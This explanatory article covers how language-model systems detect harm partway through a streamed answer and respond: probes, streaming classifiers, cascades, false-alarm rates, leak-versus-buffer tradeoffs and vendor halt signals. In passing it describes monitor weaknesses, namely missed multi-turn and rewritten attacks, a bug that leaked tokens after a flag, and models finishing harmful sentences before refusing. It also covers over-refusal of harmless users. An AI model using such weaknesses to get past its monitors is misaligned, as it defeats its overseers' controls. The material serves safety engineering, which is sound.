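# What a language model should do when harm is detected partway through its answer

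## How an alarm can fire during an answer, and what can follow

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write an answer piece by piece, and most products show users each piece as the model writes it. An answer can therefore start out harmless and become dangerous partway through. Developers have built detectors that work while the model is still writing. An alarm is a signal, from inside the model or from a separate monitor, that the answer is probably becoming harmful. Once it fires, the system can cut the answer off, the model can back up and refuse, another model can take over, or a person can step in. These responses differ in how much harm they prevent and how much they burden people who meant no harm.

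### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. It adds that token to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text, so what it has already written becomes part of the input for what it writes next. In symbols, each step draws the next token from p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), where x₁ to xₜ are all the tokens so far, both the user's and the model's own.

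Streaming means sending tokens to the user as the model generates them instead of waiting for the full answer. In Anthropic's API, a streamed answer arrives as a series of events. One opens the message, others carry the text in pieces, and one closes it. Users like streaming because they don't have to wait, but they may read a harmful sentence before it can be removed.

In an invented example, a user asks which cleaning products under the kitchen sink are dangerous together. The model begins with good advice to store certain products apart, open a window and leave the room if a smell develops. It then starts a sentence about how someone could deliberately produce toxic gas in quantity, and an alarm fires a few words into that sentence.

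Developers do write down the line that this answer crosses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives example rules for a chemical-weapons filter. The rules permit high-school chemistry and explanations of the properties of household chemicals, but prohibit help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up restricted chemicals.

### Why a harmful answer tends to continue

If nothing intervenes, the model will probably finish the harmful sentence, because next-token prediction is good at continuing a text in the direction it has already taken. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this tendency autoregressive consistency in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Under their formal definition, for any small number ε there is a position in the text after which the model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They tested a weaker version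 on two of Meta's open-weight models without safety training, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions and then stayed high.

The same tendency may explain why safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness Qi and colleagues had described earlier. When a model is trained on complete refusals, the tokens after "I cannot" teach it almost nothing, because even a model without that training can supply them. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this. At late positions, the gradient available for training is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the model's parameters affect its raw scores, so the model can learn less as ε shrinks. But the probabilities they measured are around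 0.5, which makes ε about a half and the bound too loose to guarantee a small gradient. They also present these measurements only as a soft analogue of the theorem's assumption. The theorem therefore makes the direction of the effect plausible but gives little indication of its size. If this explanation is right, safety training has the least effect on the part of the answer where a mid-answer alarm fires.

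*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also traced what happened inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it received a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. The model began to comply. Early in the harmful sentence it still had about a 5 percent chance of switching to a refusal, and a little later about 30 percent of its continuations avoided complying in some way. Once it had named a first ingredient, it almost always continued to the end of the clause or sentence, and it refused only at the next sentence. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), a plain-language account of the same work, attributes the delay partly to internal pressure towards grammar and coherence, which kept the sentence going even when the model had detected that it should refuse. This fits the statistical picture well, but it is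 one prompt and one model, and the tracing method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

The pull toward further compliance may extend across whole conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell on one prompt from 0.46 at the deepest turn of the shorter conversations to 0.28 in the longer ones. The simulated user's messages had generally become more innocent over the same stretch, so the latest message alone can't explain the decline. The paper tentatively suggests that the assistant's earlier compliant replies make further compliance more likely. Anyone designing a response to an alarm therefore has reason to consider what stays in the conversation afterwards, as well as what the user has read.

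### Where the alarm can arise

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B). Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called hidden activations, which encode what the model has computed about the text so far. An alarm can come from the model itself as it uses these activations, from a small detector that reads them, or from a separate program that reads only the text.

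The alarm in the model's own processing is the hardest to observe. In the Haiku case, Lindsey and colleagues found groups of internal features (patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning) that represented harmful requests. These combined with features that mark the start of a new sentence to promote the late refusal. The harmful-request features responded once the model had restated the request in its answer, and were hardly active before then. Some alarms cannot fire on the prompt, however good the detector, because the evidence does not exist until the answer has begun.

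A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of the text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Their probes read users' prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) needed a probe that could score an answer in progress at every token, but their training labels covered whole exchanges. They averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window so that one odd token could not get an answer flagged. They also weighted the training so that the probe could rate a harmless opening as harmless even if the exchange later became harmful. On the kitchen-sink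 answer, such a probe should not raise an alarm during the advice about windows.

A streaming classifier is usually a second language model that scores the partial answer as it grows. Sharma and colleagues' classifier estimates at each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and blocks the output when the estimate passes a threshold. Classifiers differ in how much text they check at a time. The one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels every token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. According to *SentGuard* (2026), single tokens carry too little meaning, which leads to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms. Its classifier checks whole sentences and releases only those that pass, so the user sees the text slightly after the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues check batches of tokens together with the user's prompt, because the prompt often reveals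 the meaning of coded language that looks innocent on its own.

All of these detectors have only the text written so far. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two opposite errors to this limit, blocking sensitive but harmless answers and missing disguised attacks. One remedy is the classifier in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which estimates how harmful the likely continuations are, so that an alarm can fire before the first harmful word. In the kitchen example, the alarm would fire at "to produce this gas on purpose" instead of three steps into the method.

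Large developers now use several kinds of safeguard at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safety training, activation classifiers on the two larger versions of the model that can stop an unsafe answer during generation, and a separate scan of certain conversations that blocks unsafe output in real time.

### Detecting is not acting

A model can give a harmful answer even when its internal activity signals danger. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) trained a separate probe at each layer of a model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. By layer 16, the probe scored 0.946 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had a positive danger signal at layer 20 and still ended in a harmful answer.

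They also looked for where the signal gets lost. They kept the prompt and the model fixed and changed whether one later layer ran while the model processed the prompt. In six cases, skipping a single layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, even though the danger could already be read from earlier layers. In one case, running a layer that the model had been skipping turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Such reversals were rare, and another 170 refusals did not change.

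Two details limit how far the 62 cases generalize. The probe read the last token of the prompt, so its warning came before the answer started rather than partway through it. Li and Harris were also studying models that skip layers to save computation, which itself damages safety. On one set of adversarial prompts, the harmful-answer rate was 8.33 percent for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 41.67 percent for a layer-skipping version, so the rate of 62 in 200 should not be expected from a normal model. The cases still show that detecting harm is separate from refusing, and the Haiku case shows the same separation within an answer, where the model could refuse only after finishing a sentence.

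Systems built around a model also separate detecting harm from acting on it, and engineers choose how to connect the two. *FreoStream* defines a judgement for each token, safe or unsafe, and a separate action, continue or block, with a rule that "unsafe" always leads to "block". Other designs don't fix the action this way. Kramár and colleagues say only that a score above the threshold allows the system to run some mitigation. In the Qwen3Guard design, the surrounding software determines whether to interrupt. Cunningham and colleagues send a flagged exchange to a stronger classifier, so the first alarm doesn't stop the answer by itself. According to NeuralTrust, a security company that summarised OpenAI's card, GPT-5.6 pauses the stream when an activation classifier fires, and a separate check determines whether to block or resume.

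A bug can also let output continue after an alarm. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of their system, with cash rewards for success, and one report at first seemed to show a method that worked on the vast majority of forbidden questions. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag, which is enough for a solid paragraph of instructions. Detection delay is the number of tokens between the first harmful token and the moment the system's response takes effect, so it includes slow reactions as well as slow recognition. Leaked output is the harmful text that reaches the reader in the meantime.

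### The possible responses

The alarm has fired a few words into the dangerous sentence about the gas. The main options are these.

| Response | What happens to the chemistry answer | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The text breaks off at once, with or without a notice | The system |
| Gibberish | The sentence dissolves into meaningless words | The model, after training called representation rerouting |
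| Backtracking | A refusal or other safe text replaces the dangerous sentence, or the whole answer | The model writes the replacement; the system must clear the old text from the screen |
| Safe completion | The answer drops the procedure and goes on to first aid and storage | The model |
| Fallback | Another, usually less capable, model takes over the question | The system |
| Hidden degradation | The answer continues with vague or wrong steps, and nothing tells the user | The model or the system |
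| Escalation | The answer waits for a decision | The system pauses; a person decides |

Some monitors raise alerts without changing or delaying the answer. OpenAI runs one alongside GPT-6 Astra to detect misaligned behaviour. Its alerts may help with later incidents, but they don't stop the current user from receiving a harmful procedure.

A halt by the system doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, which helps when an attacker has already talked the model into complying. But a halt also cuts off the first-aid advice, which the model could finish if its training has taught it to change course mid-answer despite the pull described above. Software that receives the answer can often tell a halt from a refusal by the model. Anthropic's developer guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, explains that the model's refusal arrives as ordinary text, while the streaming classifier ends the answer with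 a special stop code, a policy category and a short explanation. The guide also tells developers to remove or rephrase the offending turn before continuing, or to retry the request on a different model. Anthropic makes that switch itself for biology requests to its Fable 5 model. When a classifier fires, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less knowledge that a malicious user could exploit.

Five tests are enough to compare the options.

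1. Harm left. How much of the procedure has the reader already got, and can they get the rest by asking again?
2. Cost to innocent users. What does the response do to somebody who only wanted a safe kitchen, or whose answer was harmless all along?
3. Information given to attackers. What could an adaptive attacker, one who reads each response and changes the next attempt accordingly, learn from it?
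4. State of any unfinished task. If the model was halfway through editing files or placing an order, what condition does the response leave them in?
5. Training and testing. Can developers teach the response reliably, and can they check that it works once the alarm has fired?

The tests soon conflict. A notice that the answer stopped because it was describing how to make a toxic gas would help the worried householder ask a better question, but it would also help an attacker do so.

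## Deciding how strongly to react

How strongly a system should react depends on how likely the alarm is to be right, and on the consequences of each response if the alarm is right or wrong. If alarms were almost never false, the system could cut off every flagged answer. Current detectors are good, but harmful answers are so rare that most alarms can still be false.

### How accurate the detectors are

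The most thoroughly documented system is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute checks everything and one that uses more checks only what the first flags. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe as the first detector. In their worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the system computes a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In tests on recorded attacks, a combination of this kind performed better than either detector alone, apparently because the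 two make different mistakes.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a December 2025 test in which the system ran in shadow mode on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring exchanges without interfering with them. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal, an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent that the first Constitutional Classifiers had refused. The paper puts the extra computation at about 1 percent of what the model itself uses, down from 23.7 percent.

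The comparison with 0.38 percent slightly overstates the new design's advantage. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
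| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final design refuses slightly more often than the cascade of two language models, but it uses about an eighth as much compute and attackers broke it less often. It also uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier.

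The breach figures come from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to help its developers find weaknesses. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final design. They found one serious breach, defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful answers the system catches. Experts outside the bounty programme also found attacks that worked across most forbidden questions against the cascade of two language models, although finding them took automated tools and a lot of effort.

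Kramár and colleagues published a fuller list of errors for their Gemini probes, which detect cyberattack requests in prompts. The probe they selected flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary harmless prompts and 6.7 percent of harmless questions about security. It missed 8.6 percent of short, plain attack requests, 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns, and 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as a narrative. They also gave the same job to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It missed half as many of the multi-turn and rewritten attacks but flagged harmless security questions twice as often.

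They then combined the probe and Flash using two thresholds. The system accepts prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest, about 8 percent, to Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

### Why an unfinished answer is harder to judge

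A detector that does well on finished answers can do badly on the same answers while they are being generated. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *From Judgment to Interference*. They assembled 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with a label on every word, and trained a detector, the Streaming Content Monitor, on them. For comparison, they trained ordinary classifiers on whole answers, then ran them on each answer after every new token.

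Performance was measured by the macro F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 100. A whole-answer classifier with 7 billion parameters scored 92.75 on finished answers and 78.60 on answers still being generated. Nearly all of the drop came from false alarms, as the classifier still caught 98 percent of harmful answers but flagged 37 percent of harmless ones. The Streaming Content Monitor of the same size scored 97.45 and needed, on average, only the first 18 percent of a harmful answer's tokens.

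Part of the problem lies in the labels. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. If every token inherits the label of its whole exchange, the shared paragraph counts as harmful in one case and harmless in the other. A classifier trained this way learns to score the paragraph at 0.5, as Cunningham and colleagues explain. Their weighted training avoids this by giving the token at position t the weight:

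wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's smoothed score at that token, the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. A harmless-looking token has a low score and so gets almost no weight, which means training barely penalises the probe for giving low scores to the opening of a harmful exchange. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty.

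A streaming classifier checks the same answer many times, which raises the risk of a false alarm, and a single alarm can end the answer. If each check had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, an answer with 200 checks would have an 18 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Real checks overlap heavily, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the length of the answer.

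A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence before it stops an answer. Li and colleagues' monitor stops an answer only after k tokens have looked harmful. As they raised k from 1 to 10, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84 to 98 percent, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99 to 91 percent. They suggest a low k for a children's product and a higher one for customer service.

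Training data can also teach a detector to ignore the answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this in the first version of their streaming guard. In almost 98 percent of the harmful answers in its training data, the harm began at the first token, so the guard could do well from the prompt alone. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe throughout and one that turned harmful partway. It got 13.9 percent of the pairs right and flagged both answers in 45.8 percent. On the harmful answers, its typical alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began. A guard like this could cut off the kitchen-sink answer during the advice about opening a window.

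Retraining the guard on 106,043 new answers, in which each safe answer was paired with a similar harmful one, cut its false-alarm rate on six public benchmarks from 23 to 14.3 percent and its miss rate from 30.2 to 19.5 percent. An earlier attempt only relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false alarms, but the share of harmful answers the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points because it had started to treat whole topics as safe.

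*SentGuard* supports the case for training on partial text. When its developers added unfinished answers to the training data, the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences rose from 61 to 89 percent on one public benchmark. On their own test set, the version of Qwen3Guard built for whole answers flagged 45 percent of safe answers at some point, while the streaming version flagged 13 percent. A detector's accuracy on finished answers is therefore a poor guide to how often it will interrupt people.

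### How many alarms are true

Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and the system flags 95 percent of harmful exchanges and 0.05 percent of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, the 100 harmful ones produce 95 true alarms, and the 999,900 harmless ones produce about 500 false alarms. Only about 16 percent of the alarms are true.

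In general, if b is the share of exchanges that are harmful, c the share of those that the system catches, and f the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, the probability that an alarm is true is:

p = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

The 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the real figure will differ between products. The 95 percent is also an assumption, though it matches Anthropic's figure for how many test attacks the first Constitutional Classifiers blocked. Determined attackers may succeed more often than the attacks in a fixed test set. The 0.05 percent comes from Cunningham and colleagues' shadow run, where it was the share of all traffic flagged, including any true alarms. If the 95 true alarms were among those 500, p would be 19 percent instead of 16.

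The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on b, the fraction of exchanges that are harmful. Among accounts already under suspicion, perhaps 1 exchange in 100 is harmful. The same detector would then give 9,500 true alarms and 495 false ones per million exchanges, so 95 percent of its alarms would be true.

Benchmark results can overstate how reliable a monitor's alarms will be when harmful answers are more common in the benchmark than in real traffic. About 44 percent of the answers in Li and colleagues' data are harmful, and on their test set 97 percent of the 7-billion-parameter monitor's alarms were correct. But the monitor also flagged 2.3 percent of harmless answers. If its error rates stayed the same on traffic with one harmful exchange in 10,000, about 0.4 percent of its alarms would be correct.

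The same arithmetic explains why Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a cascade. Its probe sends 5.5 percent of traffic to a second stage, or 55,000 exchanges in every million. If only 100 of the million are harmful, fewer than 1 in 500 of the probe's alarms can be correct. That is too few to justify halting on the probe's alarm alone, but checking the flagged exchanges again takes little compute.

Averages also don't show which users get the false alarms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports tests of Claude Fable 5 by the evaluation company Vals AI. Counting the model's refusals as failures lowered its overall score only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. A chemistry student may get several false alarms in an afternoon, while someone who asks about spreadsheets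 may never get one.

### Weighing missed harm against false alarms

With an estimate of p, a developer can compare responses by their expected loss:

expected loss = p × harm left + (1 − p) × cost to an innocent user

"Harm left" is the harm that still occurs if the answer was dangerous. This example uses invented numbers for two of the possible responses. Redirecting the model to a safer answer leaves 10 units of harm, because the model may still reveal something useful to a malicious user, and makes an innocent user 1 unit worse off. Halting leaves 2 units of harm but makes an innocent user 4 units worse off, because they lose the rest of the answer.

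| Response | Expected loss at p = 0.16 | Expected loss if the harm is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | 0.16 × 10 + 0.84 × 1 = 2.44 | 0.16 × 100 + 0.84 × 1 = 16.84 |
| Halt | 0.16 × 2 + 0.84 × 4 = 3.68 | 0.16 × 20 + 0.84 × 4 = 6.56 |

Even when the detector is equally unsure about two harms, redirecting can be better for the ordinary one and halting much better for the severe one. So it can be right to respond more strongly to a weak alarm about a nerve agent than to a fairly confident alarm about insults.

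The rule also gives the probability at which the better response changes. Halting leaves 8 units less harm than redirecting, but an innocent user loses 3 units more. Halting is the better choice when 8p is greater than 3(1 − p), or when p is above 3/11, about 27 percent. If the harm is ten times larger, the threshold falls to 3/83, or 3.6 percent.

Another option is to let the answer continue, which leaves 20 units of harm but has no downside for an innocent user. Redirecting is better than continuing once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. The best response therefore becomes stronger as p crosses successive thresholds.

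| Best response | Ordinary harm | Harm ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Let the answer continue | p below 9% | p below 1% |
| Redirect | 9% to 27% | 1% to 3.6% |
| Halt | p above 27% | p above 3.6% |

Grading the reaction reduces the total loss because some alarms are much more credible than others. Suppose that, of 595 alarms, 60 of the 100 highest-scoring are true, as are 35 of the other 495. Under the thresholds for ordinary harm, the model would halt for the first group, where p is 60 percent, and continue for the second, where p is 7 percent. The total loss would be 980 units, compared with 1,450 for redirecting on all 595 alarms and 2,190 for halting on all of them.

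The practical way to find p is to have people label a sample of real alarms at each level of score, and to repeat this when the traffic or the detector changes. The detector's score can't be used directly as p, because a score of 0.7 from a classifier trained on data that is one-third harmful doesn't mean a 70 percent chance of harm on real traffic, where harm is far rarer.

Judgements about how bad each mistake would be are harder to defend than the probabilities, because there is no common unit for a ruined homework session and a step towards a weapon. But a developer who picks a threshold has weighed the two mistakes against each other, even if only implicitly. When Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold for their probes, they gave explicit weights of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. A given rate of false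 alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts ten times as much as the same rate of missed attacks. They justify this by the rarity of real attacks, so the weights combine how often each mistake occurs with how bad it is.

Anthropic made the opposite choice for biology. It launched Fable 5 with filters that caught almost all biology questions, and accepted the false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. It uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it still blocks. In August 2026 it retrained the filters, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model had become more capable there, which increased the possible harm and so required a lower threshold under the rule.

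Some products already let customers choose how strongly to react. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes filters that customers can set to different severity levels for each type of content, with separate settings for prompts and answers. The rule also depends on the filter's confidence, which can be low even when the flagged passage is very severe. SentGuard has an "uncertain" label between safe and unsafe, which can lead to further monitoring or an early stop. *PGuard* (2026), a detector that runs inside the software serving the model, lets the operator choose whether to report flagged content, interrupt the answer or steer it in a safer direction.

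### How much text gets out first

The harm left also depends on how quickly the response takes effect. Suppose a model writes 60 tokens a second, the detector checks the text every 32 tokens, and each verdict takes half a second. In the worst case the first harmful token comes just after a check. By the next check 32 harmful tokens exist, and the model writes 30 more while the detector works, so up to 62 tokens leak. That is about two or three sentences. In symbols:

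maximum leak = n + r × d

where n is the number of tokens between checks, r the model's speed in tokens per second, and d the time for a verdict. A faster model leaks more through the same detector. At 200 tokens a second, the worst case in this example is 132 tokens.

The system can prevent this leak by holding text back. At 60 tokens a second, the model takes just over one second to write 62 tokens, so a buffer of about a second gives the verdict time to arrive before the user sees anything harmful. The user waits that second only once, at the start, and then the text appears at its normal speed.

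This calculation assumes that the detector flags harm at the first check that includes it. If a procedure looks harmless until its fifth step, a one-second buffer won't hold back the first four. Engineers also need to address the two figures separately, because checking more often reduces n but doesn't speed up a slow verdict.

*SentGuard* measured the delay from buffering when the checks are fast. Its classifier takes 36 milliseconds per check, and the average answer in the test had 16 chunks of about 10 tokens. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to the answer. Checking one chunk while the model writes the next added only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes chunks faster than the classifier can check them, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. *ADTGuard* (2026) checks every token before release, using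 a small detector that reads the model's activations.

Cloud providers mostly hold text back by default and let customers turn this off. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that scans each chunk before sending it, and an asynchronous alternative. The standard interval between checks is 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). Microsoft's *Content streaming* also describes buffering by default. Microsoft's asynchronous filter removes the wait, but its warning can come up to about 1,000 characters late, which is roughly 250 tokens of English and four times the leak in the example.

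Other defaults are looser. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guardrails guide as warning that in the faster streaming mode, "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway (a program between an application and a model) that checks only the user's input by default, so no alarm can fire on the answer unless the operator changes the setting.

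If a system shows text before checking it, it may have to delete that text after the user has seen it. 404 Media's *Microsoft's AI Will Delete Its Own Answer Before Your Eyes* describes a user who asked Microsoft's Copilot about the slang word "gyatt". Copilot gave most of a correct definition, stopped mid-sentence, deleted everything and suggested a different topic. The deletion protected nobody, since the user had already read the answer, and it made an ordinary question look like an offence.

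Deleting a dangerous answer does even less good, because a person can take a screenshot and a program receiving the stream can save every token as it arrives. Deletion still keeps the text from someone who looks at the screen later, but a system shouldn't assume that deleted text never leaked.

Buffering makes every user wait, though very few answers are harmful. In the severe case, halting had an expected loss of 6.56. If a buffer cuts the harm left from 20 units to 5, the loss falls to 4.16, a reduction of 2.4 units per alarm. Over 595 alarms that comes to about 1,430 units, or 0.0014 units for each of the million exchanges. Buffering everything is therefore worthwhile only if a one-second wait bothers a user less than one seven-hundredth as much as a needless redirect. For harms thousands of times larger, buffering is easily worthwhile. Lenin and colleagues likewise recommend a short buffer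 where an operator can't tolerate any leak on the most severe topics.

For less extreme harms, the system can hold text back only after a low-compute detector flags the exchange. If that happens in 5.5 percent of exchanges, as with Anthropic's probe, the same benefit justifies a wait about 18 times as annoying as one imposed on every exchange, provided the probe fires before the harmful text appears. The pause in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 works in roughly this way. Most users never wait, and a user whose exchange is flagged by mistake may notice only a short pause.

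## Stopping the output with a clean halt or with gibberish

The most direct response to detected harm is to end the answer. In a clean halt, the system around the model closes the stream. Alternatively, developers can train the model so that harmful text breaks down into gibberish as it writes. Both methods leave the user with an unfinished answer, but a halt comes with a signal that other software can read, while gibberish looks like a malfunction.

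### How Anthropic's API reports a halt

Suppose an app sends the question about the kitchen sink to Claude through Anthropic's API, the interface that other programs use to reach the model. The first event in the stream has an empty "stop reason" field. When the streaming classifier fires, the text ends, and an event near the end of the stream sets the stop reason to "refusal". Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible values for this field, including "end_turn" for an answer that ended normally and "max_tokens" for one that reached the app's length limit.

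As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five policy categories that can accompany a refusal: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, requests for the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other harms. None is specific to chemistry, so the toxic-gas answer would probably fall under the general one. The category and the explanation can be empty. Anthropic advises developers to display the explanation but not to write code that depends on its wording, which can change. An earlier version of the feature included no message with a refusal, so developers had to write their own.

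Anthropic sends refusals with status 200, the number a web server uses to mark a reply as successful. Numbers in the 400s and 500s mark errors. Anthropic has little choice when an answer is halted partway through, because the server sends the status before the first word of text. But it also uses 200 when the classifier refuses before any text appears. A monitoring system that counts only errors will therefore show nothing wrong, even if the classifier is refusing half of an app's requests. In batch jobs, where a customer submits many requests together, a refused request is also labeled "succeeded".

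Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output. In the kitchen example, that means throwing away good advice about storage along with the first words of the dangerous sentence.

The app must also reset the conversation. Anthropic warns that the refusals will continue if the app leaves the refused turn in place. An app normally sends the whole conversation with each request, so the material that set off the classifier is sent again. Removing only that turn would be enough, but Anthropic's sample code clears the whole history, so an innocent user could lose an hour of work after one false alarm. Sending the same request to the same model again usually produces another refusal, although a different model will often answer it.

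Anthropic charges for an answer that is halted partway through, in every category and even if the classifier raised a false alarm. If a request contains 412 tokens and the classifier fires after 150 tokens of answer, the customer pays for all 562 at normal rates. When the refusal comes before any text, Anthropic charges only in the categories for biology, competing AI models and internal reasoning, where it measured few false alarms as of September 2026. These charges for early refusals are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards.

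### How software mistakes a cut-off answer for a finished one

If a program collects the text but ignores the stop reason, nothing in the text shows that the answer is incomplete. Suppose a hardware shop uses a model to write a leaflet listing pairs of cleaning products that customers should never store together. The classifier halts the answer after three of seven pairs, and the shop's software prints the leaflet anyway. A customer who reads it will reasonably assume that the other four pairs are safe, so the halt has created a danger that the full answer would have prevented.

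It is easy to write code that treats a halted answer as a complete one. One sample function in Anthropic's guide to stop reasons assembles a long answer in up to three instalments. It requests another instalment only if the last one reached the length limit, and otherwise returns the text it has. If the classifier refuses the second instalment, the function returns the first as though it were the whole answer. The same guide tells developers to check the stop reason every time, and another of its samples handles refusals.

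In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running longer tasks, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", the same as a finished turn. Developers therefore have to check both the stop reason and the accompanying details, and treat the turn as refused if either contains "refusal".

Software can avoid most of these errors by accepting an answer only when its stop reason is on a short list of acceptable ones, and treating any answer with an unfamiliar stop reason as incomplete. Anthropic also recommends recording refusals separately from errors, so that developers can see a sudden rise. Without that record, a developer might first hear of a badly adjusted classifier from customers whose answers were cut off.

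### Halts at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reports some halts as errors. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent (a model carrying out a task with software tools) is following the user's instructions properly. If the system blocks a request before streaming starts, the API returns status 403 ("forbidden") with a code that identifies the cause. If it blocks the request later, the error appears within the stream.

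An error is harder to overlook than a stop reason, but many programs automatically retry failed requests because they assume the fault is temporary. OpenAI tells developers not to retry after this error. It also provides no general way to resume the conversation, and the block doesn't undo anything the agent has already done.

When OpenAI suspects that a user is violating its policies, it may delay the stream while it runs further checks. If the request fails those checks, OpenAI stops it without showing any tokens, so there is no partial answer that could be mistaken for a complete one. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean that the user has broken a rule.

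Google's API takes a third approach, described in *Safety and content filters*. When a filter blocks an answer, the API clears the content field and gives "SAFETY" or another code as the reason for stopping. It also returns scores for each type of harm. In Google's example, the blocked answer has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43. Developers can use these scores to help judge whether a threshold is too strict, which they couldn't do from a category name alone.

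An empty field is hard to mistake for a finished answer, although a streaming app may already have displayed earlier parts of the text. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, so they halt an answer only if a developer has turned them on. Google's fixed filters for material such as child sexual abuse still apply.

| | Anthropic's streaming classifiers | OpenAI's misalignment monitor | Google's content filters |
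|---|---|---|---|
| How the stop appears | Successful response with the stop reason "refusal" | Status 403, or an error within the stream | Finish reason "SAFETY" |
| Information about the cause | Category and explanation, when available | Error code | Probability and severity scores |
| Partial answer | The app should discard it | The operator should keep records and review any actions | The API clears the content field |

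### Ending the whole conversation

A system can also end the whole conversation instead of a single answer. Anthropic gave two of its models this ability in its consumer apps in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes it as a last resort for users who persist with harmful requests or abuse after the model has tried several times to redirect them. The models can also end a chat when the user asks. Anthropic instructs them not to use the ability when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

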